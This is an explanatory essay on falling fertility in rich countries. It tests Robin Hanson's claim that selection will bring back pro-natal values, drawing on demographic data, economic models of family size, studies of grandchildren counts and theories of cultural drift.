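# Falling fertility in rich societies, and whether selection will restore values that favour having children

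## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

In demography, fertility means the number of children people have, rather than the number they could have. It has fallen in nearly every society that has grown rich. This fall is part of the demographic transition, the historical shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fell first and family size later, so populations grew quickly for some decades. In most rich countries, fertility then fell below the replacement rate, at which a generation just replaces itself, and has stayed below it.

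Some writers, the American economist Robin Hanson among them, expect the decline to undo itself. On their account it comes from values that lead people to leave few descendants, and such values lose ground over the generations to pro-natal ones, meaning values that lead people to want and have more children. They point to religious communities that still have large families in the middle of rich countries. The argument runs in five steps:

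1. Wealth lowers fertility.
2. Low fertility is maladaptive: it lowers people's fitness, the number of descendants they leave, compared with an alternative open to them.
3. The tendency to have more children varies from person to person, and parents pass it on, through genes, upbringing or both.
4. Lineages that have more children therefore come to dominate, and average fertility rises again.
5. The same holds for minds that reproduce by copying, such as software copies of human brains, if anyone ever builds them.

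The later sections test these steps. Steps one and two explain how low fertility came about, and the forecast could still hold if the cause turned out to be something other than wealth. The forecast depends on steps three and four. Step four follows only if the tendency passes strongly enough from parents to children, and only if whatever is lowering fertility across a whole society does not lower it faster than selection can raise it. Neither "fitness" nor "maladaptive" implies a judgement of worth, so a childless couple can have zero fitness while living exactly the life they want.

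### Hanson's "dream time"

Hanson set out his version in *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that growth in total income must eventually slow almost to nothing. If income doubled just once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>3000</sup> in a million years, but by his count our galaxy will offer only some 10<sup>70</sup> atoms to work with. Income per person rises only while total income grows faster than population. If population keeps growing after income growth has slowed, income per person will fall until most people have little more than they need to stay alive. Hanson thinks they will still be basically happy.

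The demographic transition seems to refute the claim, since people who get richer have so far had fewer children. Hanson replies that some groups are exceptions to this trend. He names three "contrarian subgroups" that grow much faster than the people around them: the Hutterites, who farm communally on the North American plains; the Hmong, an Asian highland people with a large diaspora; and the Mormons. He argues that, over a long enough time, such groups will outgrow the economy "unless strong central controls prevent it".

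A group's starting size matters little here. Ten thousand people who increase by 2 per cent a year would pass eight billion in a little under 700 years. But the reply assumes that the group will keep its birth rate and retain its children as members for those seven centuries. Hanson's essay gives no growth figures for the three groups and no evidence on how many of their children stay. The calculation also doesn't establish when the reversal would happen. One reader, commenting beneath the essay, disputed the other premise, that people will remain free to have as many children as they like. The reader argued that whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction where it starts to cause them trouble.

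Hanson calls the present a "dream time" because people can act on false beliefs and non-adaptive values while wealth cushions their mistakes. Knowledge changes so fast that almost anything seems possible. Habits of display that once won allies now persist in permanent good times, and professional storytellers and advertisers influence people far more skilfully than anyone in a small band of hunters could. The demographic transition is one of his chief examples, because people have had far fewer children than their wealth would allow. He expects the period to be short and adaptive behaviour to return afterwards.

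The essay conflates false beliefs, which are mistakes about the world, with values, such as wanting one child, which are not mistakes about anything. Only the claim about values bears on fertility. Hanson came to a similar view. Shortly before the essay's fifteenth anniversary, he wrote on Overcoming Bias that he had let the matter of delusions distract him. He had noticed that the world was losing cultural variety and that selection had weakened, but he had missed how much faster cultures were now changing from within. He also had not thought much about how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. He now calls the process cultural drift, meaning cultural change that selection no longer keeps adaptive.

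Others reach the same forecast with different arguments. The economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page argue that part of the variation in family size is due to genes, so selection should push fertility up even without a revival of traditional culture. The political scientist Eric Kaufmann argues that strict religious communities, which have many children and keep them in the faith, make up a growing share of the population in otherwise secular countries. Step five is Hanson's own extension, which he worked out in his book *The Age of Em*.

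### Measuring fertility

The figure that newspapers usually quote is the total fertility rate: the number of children a woman would have if she lived through today's birth rates at every age. Statisticians take one year and, for each age *a* from 15 to 49, divide the births to women of that age (*B<sub>a</sub>*) by the number of women of that age (*W<sub>a</sub>*). Then they add up the results:

TFR = Σ *B<sub>a</sub>* / *W<sub>a</sub>*

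If six women in every hundred gave birth at each of those 35 ages, the rate would be 35 × 0.06 = 2.1.

The rate describes a hypothetical life, and it can mislead when women change the timing of births. If every woman still has two children but younger women start later, the rate drops for some years because the older women have finished and the younger ones have not begun. Completed fertility, the number of children that each birth cohort ends up with, does not change. Births are being delayed in this way in the United States. *US fertility rates drop to record low in 2025 as births fall* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarised provisional official data for 2025, which show the birth rate falling by about 4.4 per cent among women aged 25 to 29 and rising by about 2.7 per cent among those aged 30 to 34. The gains at older ages have been too small to make up for the losses at younger ones, so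 delay explains only part of the decline. Completed family size matters more for selection than any single year's rate.

Replacement fertility is about 2.1 children per woman rather than two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can become mothers. The figure is higher where more children die.

### Two families over three generations

Selection happens when people differ in some trait, the trait affects how many descendants they leave, and the descendants tend to share it. Take an island with two families, the Smalls and the Larges, and four sisters in each. Every Small woman has one child and every Large woman has three. Half of all children are girls, nobody dies young, and daughters have as many children as their mothers did. Counting only the women, the island develops like this:

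| Generation | Small women | Large women | Average children per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Third | 1 | 9 | 2.8 |

Replacement on this island is exactly two children per woman. The islanders start at that rate and are well above it by the third generation, though no woman has wanted more children than her mother had. Fertility rises only because the mix of families changes, and this is the whole mechanism behind step four.

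If a third of the Large daughters take up the Small way of life and everything else stays the same, the result changes. Of the six Large daughters in the second generation, four keep to their mothers' habits and two switch, joining the two women born Small. That leaves four of each, as at the start, and both this split and the average fertility of 2.0 stay the same in every later generation. The Larges still have three times as many children as the Smalls, but their share doesn't grow because enough of their daughters switch to offset the difference. If fewer than a third switch, the Larges' share grows, though more slowly than in the table, and if more than a third switch, it shrinks. Step three therefore needs a measurement of how much of the difference in family size passes from parent to child, as well as evidence that large families exist.

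### Where fertility stands now

The world's total fertility rate is 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990, according to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. In 1950 it was almost 5, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the "replacement level"?*, which uses the same UN series. These were still the newest official world figures in October 2026, when the UN Population Division was presenting the 2024 edition as its flagship report. [Re]Group Weekly's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism* reported that budget cuts had delayed the next edition until 2027.

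The delay matters because births in some countries have already fallen far below what the UN projected. The UN projected about 1,046,000 births in Turkey in 2026, but the Turkish statistical office counted 895,374 in 2025 and a fertility rate of 1.42, a gap reported in Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*. In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) tried to correct for such gaps and concluded that world fertility is probably already below replacement. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they put the world rate at 2.19 at most in 2026, compared with the UN's 2.23 and a world replacement rate of about 2.20. They admit that a difference of 0.01 is smaller than the likely error, and they care more about the direction of the trend than the year fertility falls below replacement.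 The UN projects that this will happen in 2036.

The United States, Britain and France have fertility rates of 1.5 to 1.6, according to UN data. The European Union's rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026). Rates in East Asia are lower. Japan's rate fell for the tenth year running in 2025, to 1.14, according to Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. Singapore's rate fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in the decade to 2025. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* notes that it fell despite large state payments to parents. South Korea's rate rose slightly, from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.8 in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan.

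Taiwan has the lowest national fertility rate. It fell from 0.885 in 2024 to 0.695 in 2025, according to interior ministry data reported by the Taipei Times (2026). If the 2025 rate held, a hundred Taiwanese women would have about 34 daughters and 11 granddaughters.

Fertility in middle-income countries is no longer very different from that in rich ones. Qazinform lists 0.87 for Thailand in 2025, the same as for Singapore, along with 1.01 for Colombia, 1.35 for Iran and 1.51 for Mexico. India's rate is 1.9, according to UN Population Fund figures in Eastern Mirror's *India's population reaches 1.46 billion, sees decline in fertility rate* (2025). High fertility remains mainly in Africa, where the average is 4.1 according to *Beyond the Headlines*, a survey of world trends by the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), an American research organisation. Somalia and Chad have the highest national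 rates, at 5.9.

The UN's *World Fertility 2024* report put fertility in 131 of 237 countries and areas, with about 68 per cent of the world's people, below 2.1 births per woman, roughly the replacement level, according to Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026). In the Population Reference Bureau's data for 2026, 121 countries and territories, with over 70 per cent of the world's people, are at or below replacement, as the Kazakh news site BAQ.KZ reported in *Әлем қартайып бара ма*. Low fertility does not shrink a population at once. The Bureau expects 58 of those 121 to have more people in 2050 than they have now, in many cases because so many of their people are still too young to have had children.

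The newest evidence also complicates step one. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick find that poor and middle-income countries account for most of the recent fall in fertility, and that women with less money and less schooling have cut back the most. They think the very rich nations may end up with the highest fertility rates in the world, though still below replacement. They see nothing in an economy that would push fertility back to 2.1, and they expect little more than a small rebound as delayed births arrive. But they allow that a change in the make-up of populations could overturn that forecast, which is how selection would have to work.

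## Why do richer societies have fewer children?

Most societies have had fewer children as they got richer, even though people usually buy more of almost everything when their incomes rise. The first step of the argument attributes this to wealth, which could mean two things. Money itself might lead people to have fewer children, or growth might lower fertility by bringing schools, paid work for women, contraception and new ideas about a good life, while money does little. Researchers can partly separate the two explanations because some people become richer while the society around them stays the same.

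### Fewer children, more spent on each

The American economist Gary Becker gave the classic answer in 1960, which is that parents care both about how many children they have and about how much they invest in each, above all in education. Richer parents spend more on each child, which makes every additional child more expensive, so they may have fewer. Economists call this the trade-off between the quantity and quality of children.

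Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues (2023), in *The economics of fertility*, a review that first circulated in 2022, turn the idea into a small model. A parent who could earn *w* by working all the time has *n* children:

*n* = *δ*/(1 + *δ*) × (1 − *γ*)/(*φ* − *pθ*/*w*)

Here *φ* is the share of working time that each child takes up, *p* the price of schooling, *θ* a child's ability without schooling, *γ* the return to schooling and *δ* the weight the parent gives to children. When *w* rises, *pθ*/*w* shrinks, so the denominator grows and *n* falls. The table shows this for three parents, using invented figures (*φ* = 1/10, *γ* = 1/2, *δ* = 3/7, *pθ* = 2,000).

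| Potential earnings | Total spent on children | Lost earnings per child | Schooling per child | Number of children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 3 |
| 80,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2 |
| 160,000 | 48,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 | 1.7 |

All three give up 30 per cent of their potential earnings for their children. The richest spends four times as much in total as the poorest, but each child costs seven times as much, so the richest has little more than half as many children.

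In the model, fertility falls across a whole country when schooling starts to pay better, which often happens as economies grow. More money does not by itself lower fertility. A windfall such as an inheritance increases the number of children, because the parent has more to spend and her time is worth no more than before. If every wage in the country doubles, fertility stays the same, because teachers' wages double too and schooling costs twice as much. The parent on 80,000 then has three children, just as the parent on 40,000 did before.

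Economists have tested the trade-off with twins, whose birth gives some parents a larger family than they planned. The extra child reduced children's schooling in India and China but made almost no difference in Norway and Israel. Doepke and colleagues think the trade-off has become much weaker in rich countries, where the state pays for school until about 18 and few families rely on their children's earnings. The twin studies test only half of Becker's idea. They measure how an extra child affects schooling, but not whether parents decide against a third child because they expect to spend so much on the first two.

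### The cost of a mother's time

Children also take time, and mothers have usually supplied most of it. Doepke and colleagues describe a couple in which the wife earns less per hour than the husband and therefore does all the childcare. If the couple spend nothing on schooling, the number of children they choose is proportional to 1 + *w<sub>m</sub>*/*w<sub>f</sub>*, where *w<sub>m</sub>* is the husband's wage and *w<sub>f</sub>* is the wife's. This expression equals 3 when she earns half as much as he does and 2.25 when she earns 80 per cent as much, so the couple have a quarter fewer children. The example is close to the actual change in American women's full-time pay, which rose from less than 50 to about 80 per cent of men's over roughly a century.

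Again, only the ratio of their wages matters. If both wages double, the couple have as many children as before. If only his wage rises, they have more, and if only hers rises, they have fewer.

The effect weakens when someone other than the mother can look after the children. The price of childcare doesn't rise with the mother's salary, so a better-paid woman can afford more of it and may have more children than a woman on a middling wage. Doepke and colleagues expect that where couples can buy nearly all the care they need, fertility falls as women's wages rise from low levels and then rises again at the highest wages.

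### Survival, contraception, schooling and norms

Lower child mortality is probably the simplest of the other explanations. The historian Niall Ferguson, on the podcast Capitalisn't, pointed out that people once had many children partly because they expected half of them to die. A couple who wanted two children to reach adulthood would then need four births on average, but only two once nearly all children survive. This can explain a large part of the historical fall, but not fertility below replacement, because such a couple would still have two children.

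Contraception lets people stop at the number of children they want. Ferguson attributes about a third of the fall in American fertility since 2007 to fewer unintended births. But fertility in the industrial countries was already well below four children per woman before the First World War, decades before the pill. Better contraception also doesn't explain why people want so few children.

Schooling could lower fertility by taking children out of paid work, which once supplied a substantial part of many families' income, and by raising the wages that women give up when they stay at home. Educated women have long had fewer children than others, but schooling may not be the reason. According to Doepke and colleagues, some researchers have used changes in compulsory schooling laws and in the age of school entry to compare otherwise similar women with different amounts of education, and found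 that more education did not lower fertility. Such rules add only a little schooling, so these studies can't show what happens when most of a generation goes to university.

Small families can also spread by example. Kearney and Levine (2026) collect studies of this in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?* Brazilian television serials about small families lowered fertility among viewers, as did American reality programmes about the difficulties of teenage mothers. Workers whose colleagues have fewer babies go on to have fewer themselves. Some researchers have found an effect in the other direction, with births rising after papal statements on the family. Some evolutionary writers explain such imitation by a human habit of copying prestigious people, which the next section discusses.

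These studies show that norms can change how many children people have, but not how much of the decline in fertility is due to norms. Imitation may do more than high wages to explain why fertility in Thailand and Colombia is now as low as in much richer countries, since people don't have to be rich to copy a family they see on television.

### Three comparisons

Evidence about income and fertility may compare rich and poor countries, one country at different dates, or richer and poorer people within a country. These comparisons can give different answers, so a result from one doesn't necessarily hold for the others. People often quote the evidence without saying which comparison it uses.

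Richer countries used to have much lower fertility than poorer ones. In 1970 almost every country with an income per head below $1,000 (in 2010 prices) had a fertility rate above five, and most countries above $20,000 had a rate below three, according to Doepke and colleagues. The very poorest countries still have higher fertility than rich ones, but among rich countries, higher income no longer goes with lower fertility. In their data for 22 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, the correlation between income per head and fertility was negative until the mid-1980s and turned positive in 1987. The correlation between fertility and the share of women in the labour force changed even more, from about −0.5 in 1980 to about 0.75 a decade later. Kearney and Levine find that in 2024 countries with more working women still did not have lower fertility.

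Within countries, fertility has fallen over the long run as incomes rose, but not steadily. In eleven industrial countries, women had between four and five children for most of the nineteenth century, and the number dropped quickly from around 1900. Fertility rose again in the baby boom of the 1950s, although people were getting richer. The boom was much larger in Allied countries that had fought in the Second World War than in neutral ones. Doepke and colleagues suggest that women who took jobs during the war kept them afterwards, which left fewer openings for younger women, who married and had children earlier. From the mid-1980s, fertility levelled off in many rich countries while incomes kept rising. Neither episode should have happened if income alone lowered births at a steady pace.

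Within a country at one time, richer and better-educated couples used to have fewer children than poorer ones. In the United States the difference was still there among women born around 1948, though smaller than for earlier generations. It has since weakened further, at least by education:

- In 1980 American women had fewer children at every step up in education. By 1990 women with postgraduate degrees had about as many as college graduates, and in the two most recent samples they had more.
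- Among Black American women fertility still falls at each step, and the most educated have only about half as many children as the least educated.
- In France and Germany, between 2014 and 2018, the most educated women had more children than those one step below them. In Italy and Spain fertility hardly differed among women who had finished secondary school.

The trend has continued since. Hellstrand, Andersson and colleagues (2025) report that first births in the Nordic countries have fallen fastest among less-educated men and women, which fits what Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick found worldwide. Education is only a rough guide to income, and in most of these countries the least educated women still have the most children. But the best-off groups no longer have the fewest children, so it is hard to maintain that having more money makes a person in a rich country want fewer.

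### Does very high development bring births back?

In 2009 the demographers Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari reported that the old link between income and fertility had reversed at high levels of development. They compared fertility with the Human Development Index, a United Nations score from 0 to 1 that combines life expectancy, schooling and income per head. Fertility fell as the score rose to about 0.86, then rose with further development. Other researchers found the same pattern using income per head alone. In 2011 the three demographers added that the upturn happened only where women and men were fairly equal.

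The finding suggested that rich countries could escape low fertility without selection, simply by getting richer. But Bongaarts and Sobotka argued in 2012 that much of the rise reflected the timing of births, because women had stopped putting them off. Harttgen and Vollmer's *A Reversal in the Relationship of Human Development With Fertility?* (2014) showed that the upturn vanished under the UN's revised formula for the index, or when the index's health, schooling and income parts were examined separately. Lesthaeghe and Permanyer found that within Europe the pattern came from combining two groups of regions. The north and west were richer and had more children than the south and east, but within each group, more developed regions did not have higher fertility.

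Support for the rebound continued for some years. Fox, Klüsener and Myrskylä (2018) studied 256 regions in 20 European countries between 1990 and 2012 and found that in most of the countries the link between development and fertility had become less negative or even positive (*Is a Positive Relationship Between Fertility and Economic Development Emerging*). Klüsener said in a Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research press release that development was "no longer acting as a contraceptive for developed regions".

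By then, however, births were falling again. *A decade of TFR declines suggests no relationship between development and sub-replacement* (Gaddy, 2021) repeated the 2009 test with data up to 2018. In the 27 countries that had reached a score of 0.8 by 2000, the average fertility rate rose by 0.108 between 2000 and 2010, then fell by 0.159 between 2010 and 2018. Leaving aside Israel, only Czechia and Germany had more than a negligible rise in the later period. Over the longer run, in 40 highly developed countries, a gain of 0.05 on the index was associated with a change in fertility of −0.032, with a margin of error that includes zero. There was no upturn among countries with high gender equality either.

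*Revisiting the J-shape* (Schubert, Dudel and colleagues, 2023), which Myrskylä co-wrote, followed the American states from 1969 to 2018. It found the J-shape over the whole period, but no link between development and fertility in the years after the 2008 recession. In 2026 the demographers Marois and Lutz reported, using data up to 2023, that higher development once again clearly goes with lower fertility across the world, according to their institute, IIASA. But a worldwide comparison includes so many poor countries with large families that it would show this pattern even if fertility rose slightly at the highest levels of development. Gaddy's comparison of rich countries alone is a better test for such a rise, and he finds none.

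So the 2009 curve probably described a real but temporary recovery, which happened partly because people had stopped delaying births. In *With a Whimper*, the economists Geruso and Spears (2023) write that they know of no population that fell to low fertility and then returned to a rate high enough to keep it from shrinking.

### Why prices and incomes explain so little

Doepke and colleagues concluded that the old explanations no longer worked well because rich societies had changed. Most women now expect to have both a career and a family, so fertility depends on how easily they can combine them. Public childcare and other family policies, fathers who do their share, approval of working mothers, and flexible jobs all make this easier. In surveys, couples rarely have another child unless both partners want one, and where fathers do little childcare, women are more often the ones who refuse.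 The five countries where men did the most housework and childcare in a 2012 survey all had fertility of at least 1.8, and the five where men did the least were all below 1.5. The economist Goldin (2025), in *The Downside of Fertility*, argues that women gain more than men from giving up traditional roles, and that a woman who doubts a man will give them up too may put off having children until it is too late.

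However, fertility has since dropped in the countries that best fit this explanation. Between 1990 and 2024 it fell by 25 per cent in Norway, 33 per cent in Sweden and 30 per cent in Finland, according to Nordic Statistics' *Record low fertility in the Nordics*. Fathers' help at home and access to nurseries may still explain why Norway has had more children than Italy in a given year, but combining work and family surely did not become much harder in Norway, Sweden or Finland over those decades.

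Kearney and Levine go further and doubt that prices and incomes explain much of the recent decline. Their 2025 paper, *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, sets out the argument, and their 2026 brief summarises it. Their main reason is that fertility has fallen from one birth cohort to the next. American women born between 1973 and 1977 had about 2.2 children each, and each later cohort has had fewer by the same age. A recession or a jump in childcare costs can explain a drop in births in a single year, but it doesn't readily explain why women born later have fewer children at every age. A price change in the middle of a woman's childbearing years may also come too late to affect how many children she has, because she has already settled on a job, a home and a partner.

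The evidence on subsidies also suggests that money has a limited effect on births. Kearney and Levine cite a review of about two dozen studies, which found that payments worth 10 per cent of a household's budget raise births by between 0.5 and 4.1 per cent. Even at the top of that range, and if the effect grew in proportion to the payment, raising American fertility from 1.62 to 2.1 would take payments worth about 70 per cent of a household's budget. Kearney and Levine estimate that raising it from 1.62 to 1.64 through childcare spending would cost $280 billion. Longer paid leave had no effect on completed fertility in California, Norway, Sweden or Austria. Fertility in Singapore has kept falling despite state payments. The country has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year, IntelliNews reported.

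Kearney and Levine propose that the cause is "shifting priorities". They suggest that young adults now have many other ways to lead a satisfying life, and that parenthood has become a lower priority. In a 2023 American survey by the Pew Research Center, 71 per cent said that an enjoyable career was very or extremely important for a fulfilling life and 61 per cent said the same of close friends, but only 26 per cent said so of having children. These figures are consistent with the proposal, but a single survey can't show that people's priorities have changed. "Shifting priorities" also describes the decline more than it explains it, unless we know why priorities shifted. Kearney and Levine suspect a mixture of changing norms and economic opportunities.

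### How much of this is wealth itself?

Most studies find that people have more children when they become richer and those around them don't. Doepke and colleagues report that births usually rise when men's earnings rise for reasons outside their control. According to Kearney and Levine, a $10,000 rise in house prices in the United States in the 2000s raised births by 5 per cent among homeowners, who had become richer, and lowered them by 2.4 per cent among people who didn't own a home. These results suggest that money itself doesn't put people off having children.

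But these studies hold the surrounding society fixed, while economic growth changes it. Growth raises women's wages, increases the return on schooling, and creates more leisure activities that parents of small children have to give up. Growing wealth across a society may therefore lower fertility even though a windfall to one family raises it. Nobody can test this by experiment, and Geruso and Spears say that nobody really knows yet why fertility is falling almost everywhere.

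"Wealth-driven" is therefore a fair description of the historical pattern, in which families became smaller as countries grew richer. But it explains individual decisions poorly and is an increasingly poor guide to which countries have few children. Most of the likely causes first came with wealth, but schools, contraceptives and television now reach countries long before high incomes do. Hanson expects incomes to eventually fall back to near subsistence. If small families no longer depend on wealth, becoming poorer would not by itself make families large again, and fertility would have to recover through selection.

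## Is having few children a failure of adaptation?

Selection can bring large families back only if small families leave fewer descendants in the long run. But a couple who raise two children instead of four can give each a better start in life. If those two then have enough children of their own, the couple could end up with more descendants than if they had raised four. Low fertility would then be adaptive, and selection would preserve it.

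### Why small families might leave more descendants

The idea has roots in the work of the ornithologist David Lack, who argued that birds lay about as many eggs as they can find food for, because if they laid more, fewer chicks would survive. Biologists test this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests to make some broods larger and others smaller. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) review the results in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*. In some studies the unaltered broods did best, as Lack predicted, while in others the enlarged broods produced more survivors. But kestrels that raised enlarged broods died sooner and lost the chance to breed again. The number of chicks in one season is therefore a poor guide to how many descendants a bird will leave. Mace applies the same reasoning to people in *When not to have another baby*.

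In rich countries nearly all children survive, so small families would need some advantage other than better child survival to be adaptive. The usual candidate is higher social status. Under the trade-off Becker described, children from small families get more schooling, so they should earn more, find partners more easily and start the next generation higher up the social scale. Several theorists have built models in which this advantage eventually leads to more descendants. Colleran (2016) explains in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* that in some of these models the benefit comes during crises, when wealthy families survive at the expense of everyone else.

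A couple whose four children have 1.8 children each will have 7.2 grandchildren. A couple with two children would have more grandchildren only if those children averaged more than 3.6 each. The smaller family's descendants could also catch up gradually, but if they were richer and had families 10 per cent larger in every generation, it would still take eight generations. Throughout that time they would need to have more children than their poorer rivals, even though having few children was supposed to be what made them rich.

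### Counting grandchildren

Researchers test the hypothesis by comparing how many children people have with how many grandchildren they have. If limiting family size leads to more grandchildren, people with a middling number of children should have the most, so a graph of grandchildren against children would rise and then fall. If people from large families have as many children as people from small ones, the graph will be roughly a straight line.

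The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and three co-authors made this comparison in 1995 for men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and found a relationship close to a straight line. Men who grew up in small families did not have greater fitness than men who grew up in large ones. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) cites the result as evidence that modern fertility does not maximise fitness. But the evidence was thin, because the researchers had recruited whichever men were easy to reach and had no data beyond the next generation.

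*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) used much better data. It studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and all their descendants recorded in Swedish registers up to the end of 2009. The people in this group had 1.7 children on average, down from 3.2 for their parents.

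As the hypothesis predicts, people from small families did better at school and at work. Compared with people from families with seven or more children, those from families with one or two had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, equivalent to five points on an IQ scale. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. Some of the advantage lasted into their grandchildren's generation. Small families helped most where the parents had high status, perhaps because rich parents can buy tuition beyond what the state provides.

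None of this produced more descendants. To measure fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant could expect to have (*v*), multiplied that by the share of genes the descendant had inherited from the original person (*r*), and added up the results:

fitness = Σ *r<sub>i</sub>* × *v<sub>i</sub>*

The share is a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and an eighth for a great-grandchild. Suppose a woman's children are past childbearing, her four grandchildren can each expect one more child, and her two young great-grandchildren can each expect 1.8 children. Her score is 4 × 1/4 × 1 + 2 × 1/8 × 1.8 = 1.45.

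The correlation between a person's number of children and this score was 0.84. Part of that is automatic, because childless people score zero on both. More importantly, the relationship was essentially a straight line, even for the largest families, among people from both high-status and low-status families. People who grew up in families of seven or more also scored slightly higher, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, than those from families of one or two.

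Poorer lineages had more great-grandchildren by 2009, but only because they had children earlier. People from low-status families became parents at 25.8 on average, compared with 27.2 for those from high-status families. Having children earlier helps a lineage if the population is growing. In a population below replacement, a lineage that has equally small families at younger ages may die out sooner.

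Another Swedish team reached a similar conclusion from a genetic study of 16,268 twins born in the same years. They estimated heritability, the share of variation due to genetic differences, at 24 per cent for number of children and 16 per cent for number of grandchildren. The genetic influences on the two overlapped completely, so genes associated with having more children were also associated with having more grandchildren. If having fewer children led to more grandchildren, some genes should have lowered the first number and raised the second. The team cautioned that the result might not hold in other kinds of society.

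Bolund et al. (2017) found a slightly weaker link in Finnish family records. The genetic correlation between number of children and number of grandchildren was between 0.79 and 0.92, where 1 would mean complete overlap. It tended to be lower among people with few resources and after the demographic transition, but even 0.79 is far from the negative correlation that would indicate a reversal.

Researchers have found clearer signs of a trade-off in older, poorer populations. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The number of grandchildren did not rise linearly with births, and landless families gained less from additional births. But even in such societies, the advantages of a smaller family seldom make up fully for the fewer births. In the studies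 of births and child survival that Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder review, women with more births nearly always ended up with more surviving children, and only one study found a drop at the highest number of births. They conclude that having few children in order to advance each one makes sense only from the demographic transition onwards, and that the rewards are social and economic rather than reproductive.

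These tests have two weaknesses. Researchers can't assign children to families at random, as biologists do with chicks, and people who are wealthy or healthy may have both more children and more successful ones, which would hide a real trade-off. Goodman and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing people within the same status group, but they couldn't rule out differences in health. The tests also provide little evidence about the theory that small, wealthy families survive disasters, because Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had no famine between 1915 and 2009. However, Colleran reports that theorists have struggled to make small, wealthy lineages persist even in their models, and that there is not yet evidence of small families "cashing in" on their advantages.

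Low fertility does look maladaptive, but the Swedish couples who had few children benefited because their descendants were better educated and richer. People who want that for their children are not mistaken to have few.

### How a habit that lowers fitness can spread

Evolved behaviour can fail when the environment changes faster than genes can, which evolutionary psychologists call adaptive lag, or mismatch. On their account, people evolved to want sex and status rather than a particular number of children, because for most of human history sex led to births and status helped children survive. Contraception has separated sex from births, and modern careers have weakened the link between status and surviving children by rewarding people who spend their most fertile years studying and working. Two centuries is too short for genes to adjust. The account is plausible, but Colleran notes that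 almost nobody has worked it out in detail for fertility, which makes it hard to test.

Kaplan and colleagues offer a more specific version. Hunter-gatherers needed years to learn their skills, so parents who adjusted how much they taught and fed each child to local conditions left more descendants. Wealth took the form of food, and a woman's fertility rose and fell with how well she ate, so richer families automatically had more children. Parents still want to invest in their children's skills, but money and land do not automatically raise fertility as food did. Because more schooling continues to bring benefits, they keep spending on it, and they delay having children while they finish their own education and look for a suitable partner, which some do until it is too late.

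This theory explains delayed childbearing well, but one of its predictions fits later evidence poorly. Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2002 that below-replacement fertility was found mainly among more educated people. Since then, first births in the Nordic countries have fallen fastest among less-educated people.

Low fertility may also spread through copying. Learning everything by trial and error is slow and dangerous, so people copy others, especially those who seem successful. They often can't tell which of a successful person's habits caused the success, so they may copy all of them. Boyd and Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, pointed out that this can spread habits that lower fitness. Someone with few children has more time to compete for a prestigious position, and people in such positions have many more imitators than a parent has children. A childless teacher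 with 30 new pupils a year teaches 900 people in 30 years, while a mother of four brings up four. If even a few of the 900 adopt the teacher's way of life, it spreads although the teacher leaves no descendants.

The effects of Brazilian television serials and of colleagues' decisions about having children fit the idea of prestige copying, although neither shows that prestige was the reason people copied. In France and Germany, the most educated women now have more children than women one level of education below them, so if people imitate those at the top, larger families could in time become fashionable.

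Newson and colleagues emphasise who advises couples about having children. Relatives share genes with a couple's children, so they have an evolutionary reason to encourage births, while friends and workmates don't. In a village, most conversation is with kin. As people move to cities and their social circles widen, they hear less encouragement from family, and the number of children people consider right falls a little in each generation. Over many generations these small changes could add up to a large one, and the norm could keep falling after incomes and wages had stopped changing.

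These explanations are compatible. Colleran suggests separating how low fertility starts, how it spreads and why it lasts, because different causes may matter at each stage. For example, rising returns to schooling might have started the decline in a few places, and the decline could then have spread by imitation to places where those returns were lower.

### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Robin Hanson extends the idea of harmful copying. He argues that cultures used to adapt much as species do. Their members rarely understood why their customs worked, but groups with poor customs starved, lost wars or copied their neighbours, so better customs survived. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of one of his talks, he assumes that selection between cultures matters more than selection within them, and that the same is true of species. He thinks four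 changes have damaged this process.

1. There are fewer cultures to choose between. Hanson describes hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures giving way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single elite culture that dominates the world.
2. Cultures rarely die. Famine, plague and war once removed those that worked badly, and health, wealth and peace have made such failures uncommon. Differences in birth rates are the main pressure left, and they take centuries to have much effect.
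3. Conditions change faster. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, so customs that suit one generation may not suit the next.
4. Cultures also change faster from within, following the people they most admire. Hanson thinks those people have increasingly been activists who win status by changing values, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether the new values are adaptive.

A small formula shows why weak selection and fast change are worse together. Let *d* be the distance between a culture's values and the adaptive ones, *s* the share of that distance which selection removes in a generation, and *e* a random change from within:

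*d*<sub>next</sub> = (1 − *s*) × *d* + *e*

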